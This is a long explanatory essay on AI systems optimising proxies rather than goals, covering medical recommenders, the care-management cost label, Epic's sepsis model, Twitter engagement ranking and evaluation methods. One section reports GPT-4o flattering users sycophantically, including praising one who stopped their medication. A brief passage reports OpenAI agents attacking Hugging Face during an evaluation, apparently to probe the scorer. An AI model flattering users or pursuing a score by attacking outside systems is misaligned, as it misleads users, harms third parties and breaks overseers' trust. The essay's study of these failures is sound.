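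Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The goal was the patients' health, but the proxy put too much weight on saving money on insulin. On a health scale where higher is better, the base policy scored −72.6, and a system that maximised the proxy without the penalty scored −599. A system trained with the best version of the penalty scored −47.6, close to the −43.4 of a system trained on the true goal.

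Penalties that compared only insulin doses produced no improvement over the base policy. The ones that worked also compared the glucose levels patients ended up with. If a policy gives slightly less insulin than usual, each dose looks almost normal, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

Staying close to known practice also rules out improvements that lie far from it. In a simulated pandemic, the best penalised system achieved about a fifth of the improvement that came from training on the true goal. Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the best penalty strength, which a developer without access to the true goal would have to guess. Gao and colleagues found that a different penalty, based on how far training had moved a model's answers, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

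Developers can also impose constraints, such as a maximum rate of muscle pain. In the example with *x* and *y*, requiring *y* ≥ 0.6 stops the system at *x* = 0.8, where the goal's value is 1.4. But developers need some knowledge of the trade-off to choose 0.6. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that constraints shift the difficulty from writing a reward to writing the limits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimisation becomes safe if the machine leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. In the example, however, keeping *y* at 1 prevents *x* from rising.

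They also analyse what happens when a person regularly replaces the machine's objective with one that reflects what matters most at that point. This guarantees improvement if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. To do this, a clinic would have to keep measuring how patients are doing, but a statin's effect on heart attacks takes years to appear.

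Another approach is to optimise several objectives at once. Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*, did this for antibiotics for urinary tract infections. Broad-spectrum antibiotics are more likely to work, but overusing them breeds resistance. Their reward for each drug is

ω × (1 if the drug works) + (1 − ω) × (1 if it is not broad-spectrum).

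A separate policy was trained for each of many values of ω, so that users could choose how to balance the two objectives. Judged on past cases, some of these policies did better than the doctors on both.

Someone still has to choose ω, and this approach helps only with objectives that someone has thought to measure. In the antibiotic study, laboratories had also tested each infection against several antibiotics, including ones the patient never received. A statin system would lack this advantage, because no test shows how a patient's muscles would have felt on the other statin.

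A more ambitious idea is to make the system uncertain about its reward. In *inverse reward design*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, the system treats the written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. In unfamiliar situations, it considers several rewards that fit that evidence and can choose an action that is acceptable under all of them. A designer who wrote "lower LDL" with statins in mind has revealed little about how to judge a drug that also raises blood pressure, so a cautious system would avoid that drug.

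The method needs a list of possible true rewards and a model of how designers choose the one they write down. If no reward on the list includes blood pressure, the system won't be cautious about drugs that raise it. If the list is very broad, almost any new drug looks dangerous under some reward. A system with such a broad list would have rejected torcetrapib, but it might also have rejected evolocumab in the drug's first years on the market.

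## Which deployed systems have been found optimising the wrong thing?

Researchers and developers have documented deployed systems that optimised the wrong thing in hospitals, social networks and chatbots. These systems generally did well on their proxies, and people found the faults by measuring something else.

### A care programme that favoured expensive patients over sick ones

American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Because this extra care is expensive, health systems use algorithms to help choose who gets a place. By industry estimates, commercial algorithms of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used.

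The goal was to find the patients who would benefit most from the programme. Medical records don't show this directly, so health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. The developer used a patient's medical costs in the coming year as the label, to represent those needs. The algorithm predicted these costs from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and past costs, but did not use race.

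Health care costs leave out care that patients needed but did not get. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients, with lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so being uninsured cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport, work and child care, and to discrimination and distrust of doctors. Whatever the cause, an algorithm that predicts costs accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

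Obermeyer and colleagues could show this because they had the algorithm's scores, inputs and label, along with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm looked fair when judged on costs. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were in worse health than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, blood sugar and LDL cholesterol.

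To estimate how this affected selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%. The study did not measure how much being passed over harmed patients' health.

Doctors could have corrected some of the bias, because the hospital also asked them to consider patients who scored above the 55th percentile, but they corrected little of it. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random from patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic illness at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

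Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label. In the table, "avoidable costs" means the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% of patients | Share of active chronic illnesses in the top 3% | Black patients among the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
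| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding what its label measured, but the differences were modest, so a developer who compared the three on predictive accuracy alone could reasonably have chosen any of them. Yet that choice could nearly double the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. None of the models came near the 46.5% reached in the simulation, which swapped patients according to their actual illnesses.

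The researchers shared their results with the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. When the two teams tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This reduction was an experimental result rather than a change in patients' care, as the teams planned to include such improvements in a later version.

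Predicting illness is an improvement, but the new label, a count of chronic illnesses, depends on diagnoses, and someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed diabetes. The new label also still relies on the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from better-coordinated care, when some of them may be too ill for it to make much difference.

### A sepsis alarm trained on what doctors had already noticed

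Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot tell at first whether a patient has it. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies records software to more than half of American hospitals, released a model to predict sepsis. It calculates a score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

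Epic's sepsis model was meant to warn staff in time for them to act sooner than they otherwise would. To train it, Epic identified patients with sepsis from billing codes and set the time of onset as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh describes the result as a model of "sepsis that was recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians".

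This label leaves out the cases that doctors missed and, in the cases they caught, the hours before they noticed. The first version also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed them could raise the patient's score. That would count as a successful prediction even though the doctor already suspected sepsis.

Singh's team tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan, defining sepsis by criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the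 team's paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), reported 0.63.

The model issued alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Of the 843 it caught, only 183 involved patients who had not received timely antibiotics. An alert could have made the most difference for these patients, who accounted for about one in every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

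The label explains only part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. Michigan is one health system, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that validations of the first version have produced values from 0.47 to 0.83. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it used a definition of sepsis that did not matter clinically. The Michigan study measured missed cases and unnecessary alerts, but did not estimate how many patients died or became sicker because of them.

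Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different algorithm, which hospitals can train on their own patients, and a different label, an international definition called Sepsis-3. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first model. (The definition appeared in 2016, two years before the first model's release, so the development must have started well before that.)

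*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) compared the old and new versions of Epic's sepsis model in 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, about twice the proportion for the old one. The comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the new label, because Epic changed the algorithm and added local training at the same time.

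The new label still depends partly on what doctors do. Under Sepsis-3, a patient needs signs of organ failure and a suspected infection, and researchers count an infection as suspected only if a clinician orders a culture and gives antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis everyone missed therefore counts as not having had it. If the model flags such a patient and staff ignore the alert, the alert counts as a false alarm. Alerts could also make the model look more accurate than it is by prompting doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that define a case. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that the rate of sepsis did not change after hospitals introduced the new version, which suggests this effect was small.

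Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by running the second version at Mass General Brigham without showing its scores to clinicians. They evaluated the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis. Although the model was trained using the Sepsis-3 definition, its AUROC was highest under a definition based on Medicare's quality measure, at 0.94, compared with 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition.

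They also checked whether the model detected sepsis before doctors acted. Leaving out scores after the first order for a culture or intravenous antibiotics made no difference under Sepsis-3. But when they left out scores after the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often request when they suspect sepsis, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. In the four-system study, a similar check lowered it only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The second version therefore seems to detect some cases before doctors act, though how much warning it gives varies between hospitals.

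In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. It is also unclear whether better predictions have saved lives, because neither 2026 study was designed to measure that. Liu and colleagues cite before-and-after comparisons in which deaths fell after hospitals adopted a different sepsis system. They also cite a Wisconsin system for predicting which pupils would drop out of school, which seems to have had little or no effect on the pupils' success.

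### Ranking posts by engagement

In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply, repost, or linger for at least two minutes. Engagement can indicate that people want to see a post, but they may also reply because it annoys them, and engagement does not record whether they would have chosen to see it.

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, saying what emotions each expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

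The comparison with recent tweets matters because people choose whom to follow. If someone follows angry accounts, his feed will be angry without any help from an algorithm. Milli and colleagues measured how much the algorithm added, in standard deviations of the ratings for recent tweets:

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
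| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or own side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The algorithm did increase engagement, its proxy. In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. But users only slightly preferred the tweets it chose overall, and they liked the political tweets it chose less than recent political tweets from accounts they followed. Readers reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to leave them happier and less angry, since unhappy users might not return.

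Whether this is a mismatch depends on whose goal counts. If the company mainly wants people to stay on the site and see advertisements, engagement is a good proxy. It is a poorer proxy for what users say they want. Their answers are also an imperfect standard, since people may claim to want calm and informative posts because they would like to think of themselves as people who do.

Milli and colleagues also tried using those answers as the objective, reranking the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets from the other side. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on political opponents were about as common as before. Breaking ties in favour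 of less hostile tweets greatly reduced the hostility without showing people more from their own side. Because the reranking had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, it provides little evidence of how such a ranking would work on a whole platform.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and the study recorded their reactions to individual tweets, not lasting changes in attitude. Later experiments have looked for such changes, including a ten-day trial with 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign, which Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025. A browser extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down the users' feeds. This changed how warmly users felt towards the other party by about two points on a hundred-point scale.

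In a 2023 experiment published in *Nature* in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned X users to the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Moving people to the algorithmic feed increased their engagement and shifted some of their political opinions in a conservative direction, but did not clearly change how they felt about the other party. Moving people to the chronological feed had no comparable effect on their opinions, probably in part because the algorithm had led them to follow new accounts, which stayed in their feeds after it was switched off. Milli and colleagues had warned of this effect, which means that even a chronological feed partly reflects what the algorithm showed people earlier.

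Users could already choose a chronological feed when Milli and colleagues did their study, but X still ranks its main feed by predicted behaviour. In code X published in January 2026, a model predicts how likely a user is to take various actions, and a post's score is the weighted sum of these probabilities. Predicted likes and reposts raise the score, and predicted blocks, mutes and reports lower it. The negative weights capture strong objections, but a reader who replies to a post out of annoyance can still push it up other people's feeds.

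### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the model had become *sycophantic*: it agreed with them and praised them whether or not they deserved it. In one widely reported exchange, it congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking their medication.

OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in a post on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The company trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, each of which captures part of what makes an answer helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down often means that something is wrong with the answer. But it doesn't measure whether the answer was good for the user, and people sometimes prefer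 answers that agree with them.

According to OpenAI, the thumbs signal was probably not the only cause. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data, and each change had looked beneficial in separate tests. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs signal contributed.

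OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good before release, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy, so the company had no score to weigh against the positive results, and it released the update. It later called the release the wrong decision.

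The user trial had much the same weakness as the new reward signal, because both relied on what people liked at the time. Someone who enjoys hearing that his business plan is brilliant will rate the conversation well that day, and may find out only months later that the plan was bad. OpenAI acknowledged in an earlier post that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

Users and OpenAI staff identified the model's sycophancy within days by reading its answers. The company changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night after the release and began restoring the previous version the next day. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a release, even when user trials look good. OpenAI did not publish an estimate of how many people had received sycophantic answers or acted on them. The evidence of harm consists mostly of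 individual conversations that users posted online.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. If METR is right, the agents were pursuing the score instead of the task it was meant to measure. However, an agent's motives are hard to determine from its messages and written reasoning.

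### Learned systems for cholesterol treatment

The cholesterol mismatch is less well documented than any of these cases. Sarraju and colleagues and Krentz and colleagues each built a statin recommender that aims to lower cholesterol, but both groups tested their systems only on past records, so neither is an example of the mismatch causing harm in use.

Other learned systems in lipid care look for patients who need treatment, and a doctor chooses the drug. The Family Heart Foundation, an American charity, developed one, FIND FH, to search medical records for undiagnosed familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited disorder that causes very high LDL from birth. Specialists who reviewed samples of the flagged patients judged that about four in five needed further investigation.

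FIND FH learned to recognise the disorder from patients whom doctors had already diagnosed. Like Epic's first sepsis model, it may therefore do worst with the kind of patients doctors tend to overlook. The specialists' review doesn't address this, because it covered only people the system had flagged. A patient the system misses goes without an investigation they might have had, whereas in the cholesterol example, a system that doesn't account for adherence can recommend the wrong drug.

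A clinic could be using a recommender with the cholesterol fault without anyone having noticed. To find the fault, researchers would need a record of what the system advised for each patient, in addition to records of the patient's treatment and later health. Obermeyer and colleagues had a record of what the care-management algorithm advised.

### Where the mismatches were

The labels used to train the care-management algorithm and the sepsis model did not match what the systems were meant to predict. The developers could have found both mismatches in existing records before release, by comparing the care-management scores with illness instead of cost and by checking what the sepsis model predicted before doctors acted. Others in the industry were unlikely to point out these mismatches. The Society of Actuaries, for example, also judged ten leading algorithms for predicting patients' risk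 by how well they predicted costs.

Twitter's mismatch came from how it combined its predictions. A model can correctly predict that someone will reply angrily to a post, but the feed will still serve them poorly if the ranking formula counts every reply in the post's favour. Changing the formula can help even if the model isn't retrained. Some effects appear only after release, because people follow the accounts the algorithm shows them and may learn to write the kind of posts it promotes.

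The mismatch in GPT-4o was in the balance between several rewards. It became obvious only after release, although some testers had sensed it earlier. OpenAI could reverse the update within days because it runs the model on its own servers, whereas Epic's customers have to switch versions one organisation at a time.

GPT-4o's users could also see the fault themselves, because the flattery was in the answers they read. A patient whom the care-management algorithm ranked too low would probably never have known that it had scored him. Someone on the wrong statin would be similarly unlikely to notice the fault. If his LDL stayed high because he had stopped taking the pills, his doctor might well blame him rather than the recommendation.

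## What can evaluation reveal that the training score hides?

Developers usually test a predictive model on held-out data, records they set aside before training. The test shows whether the model has learned patterns that hold for new patients or has memorised the training records. But the held-out records use the same label as the training records, so the test cannot show that the label is wrong.

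Let *Y* be the goal, *P* the proxy and *f*(*x*) the model's prediction for a patient with characteristics *x*. A typical held-out test estimates the average of (*P* − *f*(*x*))², and more test data makes that estimate more precise. But *Y* doesn't appear in the expression, so the result is the same whether *P* tracks *Y* closely or not at all.

A worse system can get a better held-out score. Suppose a developer gives a model of medical costs new data on which patients struggle to reach a clinic. Those patients cost less, so the data makes the model's predictions more accurate, but a hospital that uses the predictions to allocate care will rank those patients lower. Liu and colleagues complain that institutions judge most such systems by predictive accuracy, with no accountability for improving results for the people affected.

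### Comparing the scores with other outcomes

The easiest remedy is to compare the system's existing scores with a recorded outcome closer to the goal, both overall and by group. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the flaw in the cost label this way. The method requires stored scores and a second outcome for the same people. Outsiders often lack the scores, and Liu and colleagues note that vendors rarely disclose their inputs or methods.

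Comparing groups matters because similar overall accuracy can hide different kinds of error. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores how likely an American defendant is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica examined it in 2016 and found overall accuracy close to what the manufacturer had reported. But when the tool was wrong, it tended to score Black defendants too high and White defendants too low.

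An evaluator of a statin recommender could check whether, among patients with the same predicted fall in LDL, women report more muscle pain than men or people over 75 stop treatment sooner. But the data may be missing for the patients who matter most, because a clinic has no LDL reading for a patient who never came back. Many of those patients have probably stopped their statin, so an audit of the remaining records could overestimate adherence.

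The evaluator also has to suspect a problem before choosing a second outcome. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) offers a more systematic approach, using a set of checks from the social sciences for whether a measure captures the concept it names. One check is reliability, or whether the measure gives similar results when the thing measured hasn't changed. A New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next under a formula based on his pupils' test results. His teaching can hardly have changed that much, so the formula was probably measuring something else.

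The other checks concern validity. The table applies them to LDL as a measure of how well statin treatment is going.

| Check | Question | Answer for LDL |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the values look plausible? | Yes, stronger statins generally produce lower readings. |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole concept? | No, it omits side effects and whatever happens after the blood test. |
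| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other sound measures of the concept? | Generally for statins, but evacetrapib lowered LDL far more than it lowered apolipoprotein B. |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something else? | Somewhat, since diet also changes it. |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related things that it doesn't include? | It predicts the effect of statins on heart attacks in most patients, but not in people on dialysis. |
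| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what people believe about the concept? | Only partly. In STAREE, lower LDL came with fewer heart attacks but no clear gain in healthy survival. |
| Consequences | What happens when people use it? | A clinic with a bonus for low readings may avoid testing difficult patients. |

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish held-out accuracy, which concerns the label itself, from predictive validity, which concerns things left out of the measure. They also warn that agreement with a measure that has the same flaw gives "a false sense of security". For example, COMPAS scores would probably correlate with those of any other tool that treats arrests as crimes. Similarly, a cholesterol system that scores well on LDL will also score well on the share of patients who meet their LDL goal, so the second score adds almost no information.

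*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies these checks to language models that grade other models' answers. If two such graders both give long answers higher scores, their agreement is weak evidence that the answers are good.

### Estimating a new policy's results from old records

Even a perfectly valid measure leaves open what would happen if doctors followed the system's advice. *Off-policy evaluation* tries to estimate this from patients whom doctors treated without the system. Many versions weight each patient's result by

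*w* = (probability that the new policy gives these treatments) / (probability that the doctors gave them),

which for a series of decisions is the product of the ratios at each step. Patients whose treatment resembled the new policy count for more. If the policy always gives one definite recommendation, patients whose doctors departed from it even once get a weight of zero.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson et al., 2018) tested a reinforcement learning policy on the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Every four hours, the policy chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward depended on whether the patient survived, so a poor proxy such as blood pressure could not explain the results.

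Of the 3,855 patients in the test data, an average of only 25 had received exactly the recommended treatment throughout their stay. A typical stay covered 13 decisions, and if doctors agree with a policy 70% of the time at each decision, they agree at all 13 for about 1% of patients. The 25 also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 decisions. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched the full treatment of only 167 patients.

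The best policy by one of the estimates was never to give either treatment, because the patients who had received neither were less ill to begin with and so more of them survived. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) points out that a "zero-drug" policy has also scored well in other sepsis research, under the same methods researchers use to justify their learned policies. Another kind of estimate, based on a model of how patients respond, was so optimistic that it implied every patient would survive and leave in about half the usual time.

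Some researchers use a simpler check, plotting deaths against the gap between the recommended dose and the dose the patient received. If deaths are lowest where the gap is zero, the policy looks good. Gottesman and colleagues got this pattern for their learned policy, but also for random doses and for no treatment. The policies mostly recommended small doses, and sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so a large gap mainly identified very ill patients.

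Choosing a statin is easier to evaluate because it involves one decision instead of thirteen, but the evidence can still come from very few patients. Sarraju and colleagues' system recommended a high-intensity statin for about 4,400 of its 8,383 test patients, while only 0.7% of the whole cohort had taken one. If the test set had the same proportion, about 58 of its patients had taken one, and the system would have recommended the drug for only some of them.

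Off-policy evaluation also estimates only the outcome the evaluator chooses. If that outcome is LDL, the evaluation can expose a false assumption that patients always take their medication as prescribed, but it cannot show whether the policy neglects their health. The records may contain too few heart attacks or symptoms to use those outcomes instead. Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to report how many patients the estimate is based on and to evaluate only policies fairly close to what doctors already do.

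### An adherence check for the cholesterol system

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet urge developers to test, before release, how a system performs when doctors follow only part of its advice. Developers can also test how it performs when patients take only some of their pills, by keeping the recommendations fixed and recalculating the results at several levels of adherence.

The two invented statins from earlier lower LDL by 50% and 35% in someone who takes every pill. The system recommends the stronger one. Under usual care, patients are prescribed the milder one and take 80% of their pills, so their LDL falls by 28%.

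| Share of recommended pills taken | Fall in LDL | Difference from usual care |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 17 points better |
| 75% | 37.5% | 9.5 points better |
| 60% | 30% | 2 points better |
| 45% | 22.5% | 5.5 points worse |

The recommendation stops beating usual care when adherence falls to 56% of pills. Developers should report this figure next to an estimate of how many pills patients will take. If the estimate is 60%, the system has almost no margin. The evaluator must vary adherence to each drug separately, because otherwise the stronger statin always ranks higher.

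In the other half of the check, the evaluator compares predicted and measured falls in LDL separately for patients who collected their prescriptions and those who didn't. Suppose LDL fell by an average of 43% in the 70% of patients who collected them and by 8% in the rest. The overall average fall would be 32.5%.

A system that predicted 43% for everyone treated every patient as taking the drug. One that predicted 32.5% has learned the average effect of missed pills, but not which patients will miss them. A prediction of 55% was too high even for patients who collected their pills. The system may have overestimated the drug's effect, or some of these patients may not have taken the pills.

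Healthy-adherer bias may account for part of the gap between patients who collected their prescriptions and those who did not. The check requires predictions that were saved when they were made and linked to pharmacy and laboratory records. It also requires follow-up tests from patients who may have stopped coming, and a clinic would probably have to telephone some of them. Like any check based on LDL, this one misses side effects that patients tolerate.

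### What does a better test cost?

A randomised trial that compares the system with usual care avoids most of the problems with old records. It can reveal a mismatch wherever it arises, including in side effects that nobody thought to include in the objective, as long as someone records them. However, measuring hard outcomes, such as heart attacks and deaths, is expensive.

Researchers commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power) and accept a 5% chance of a false positive. The corresponding constants are 0.84 and 1.96, and the square of their sum is 7.84. To detect a difference in LDL of 10 milligrams per decilitre, when patients' readings have a standard deviation of 35, each arm needs

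2 × 7.84 × 35² / 10² ≈ 190 patients.

To detect a fall in cardiovascular events from 10% to 8% over five years, each arm needs

7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200 patients.

That is about 17 times as many people, and researchers have to follow them for five years instead of a few months.

The comparison still understates how many patients a trial of events would need. Under the 22% rule from the statin trials, a 10-point difference in LDL would cut events from 10% to about 9.4%, rather than 8%, and detecting that reduction would take about 35,000 patients per arm. A fall to 8% corresponds to an LDL difference of about 35 points.

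Nobody is likely to enrol 70,000 people to test a program that chooses between statins, and it isn't clear that anyone should, because large trials have already shown how lowering LDL with a statin affects heart attacks. Those trials provide much less evidence about whether the program's patients feel worse or stop treatment sooner. A trial with about 200 patients per arm could detect a rise in muscle complaints from 10% to 20%. A trial that small wouldn't be enough for a drug without an outcome trial, such as obicetrapib, because its effect on heart attacks hasn't been established.

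### What recent trials of clinical AI measured

*Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 randomised trials with about 1.7 million patients. Twenty-two reported a significant benefit on their main endpoint, but most of these endpoints were intermediate measures of the process of care. About two-thirds of the trials followed patients for less than a year, and only seven had a low risk of bias.

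Four of the trials, published in 2025 and 2026, show the range of endpoints. One measured how long staff took to complete an ultrasound scan of the heart (a median of 151 seconds with AI and 267 without). Another measured the width of the artery after doctors had placed a stent. The largest, in Britain, covered about 1.55 million people and found no clear change in new diagnoses of heart failure after clinicians received AI stethoscopes. Only the fourth, which tested AI guidance for treating persistent atrial fibrillation (a disturbance of the heart's rhythm), had a clinical event as its main endpoint. The guidance greatly reduced recurrences over 12 months, but recurrence is not quite a hard outcome, since a monitor can detect one that the patient never feels.

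The review also includes a 2022 trial of 182 people. AI-generated nudges raised the proportion of days covered by a statin prescription by about 10 percentage points, which is a useful gain if patients took the extra pills.

Some trials did count hard outcomes. Ong and colleagues pooled trials of decision support based on medical images and found 26% fewer major cardiovascular events than with routine care, but they rated the certainty of the evidence across all their outcomes as low or very low.

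Reviewers' labels can make trial results seem to measure patients' health more directly than they do. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) rated the results of 40 out of 54 trials as positive. But its category of "clinical" outcomes includes diagnostic accuracy and adherence as well as deaths and symptoms, so patients' health did not necessarily improve in all 40. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* classified its 20 studies more strictly. Three reported only technical accuracy, 13 reported process measures such as time to diagnosis, and four recorded what clinicians did in response. None measured patients' health, including one that enrolled more than 30,000 people.

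Symptoms have received even less attention in heart care. None of the trials in *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* used patient-reported outcomes, so aching legs would have gone unrecorded unless a doctor noted them.

### Predicting long-term results from short-term ones

Technology companies face the same delay as doctors, because they run most experiments for two weeks or less but care about how users behave over years. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes the simplest solution in use, the "autosurrogate", which uses the short-run effect on a metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, to estimate the long-run effect on that metric.

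Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term measures instead. The method needs two datasets. In older records, which contain both the short-term measures *S* and the long-term outcome *Y*, the analyst estimates

index(*s*, *x*) = expected *Y* for people with *S* = *s* and characteristics *x*.

The analyst then calculates this index for everyone in a new experiment that measured only *S*. The difference in average index between the treated and untreated groups is the estimated long-term effect. For statins, *S* might include LDL, blood pressure, muscle symptoms and whether the patient refilled the prescription, and *Y* might be a heart attack within five years.

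Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training experiment whose nine-year results they already had. They treated one site, Riverside, as the new experiment, hid its later results, and used three other sites as the older records. With employment, earnings and welfare data from the first six quarters, they closely estimated the long-term effect on employment, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate.

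This works if the experiment assigned treatment fairly, the relationship between *S* and *Y* is the same in both datasets, and the treatment affects *Y* only through *S*. The last condition is the Prentice criterion, applied to a group of measures instead of one. Adding measures makes it more plausible, but it can't be tested with these two datasets because neither includes both the treatment and the outcome.

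An index combining LDL and blood pressure might have given a partial warning about torcetrapib. Based on the drug's effect on LDL alone, the expected hazard ratio was about 0.88. But the drug also raised systolic blood pressure by 5 millimetres of mercury. A 2021 pooled analysis of blood pressure trials found that lowering it by that amount cuts major cardiovascular events by about 10%, so raising it by the same amount should multiply the risk by about 1.11. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.98. The index would therefore have predicted almost no benefit, which might have made Pfizer hesitate, but it would not have predicted the 25% increase in events.

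*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that confounding can also make the index overestimate the long-term effect. An index fitted to ordinary records would attribute the benefit of careful patients' other habits to their lower LDL, and would then wrongly predict that benefit from a drug that lowers LDL.

The best safeguard is to use a surrogate index that has already predicted long-term results correctly. Athey and colleagues propose a library of indices that have done so in several studies. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) develops a similar test for medicine, which compares a treatment's effect on the index with its effect on the clinical outcome across many trials. The relationship between the two effects could still be different for a new kind of drug.

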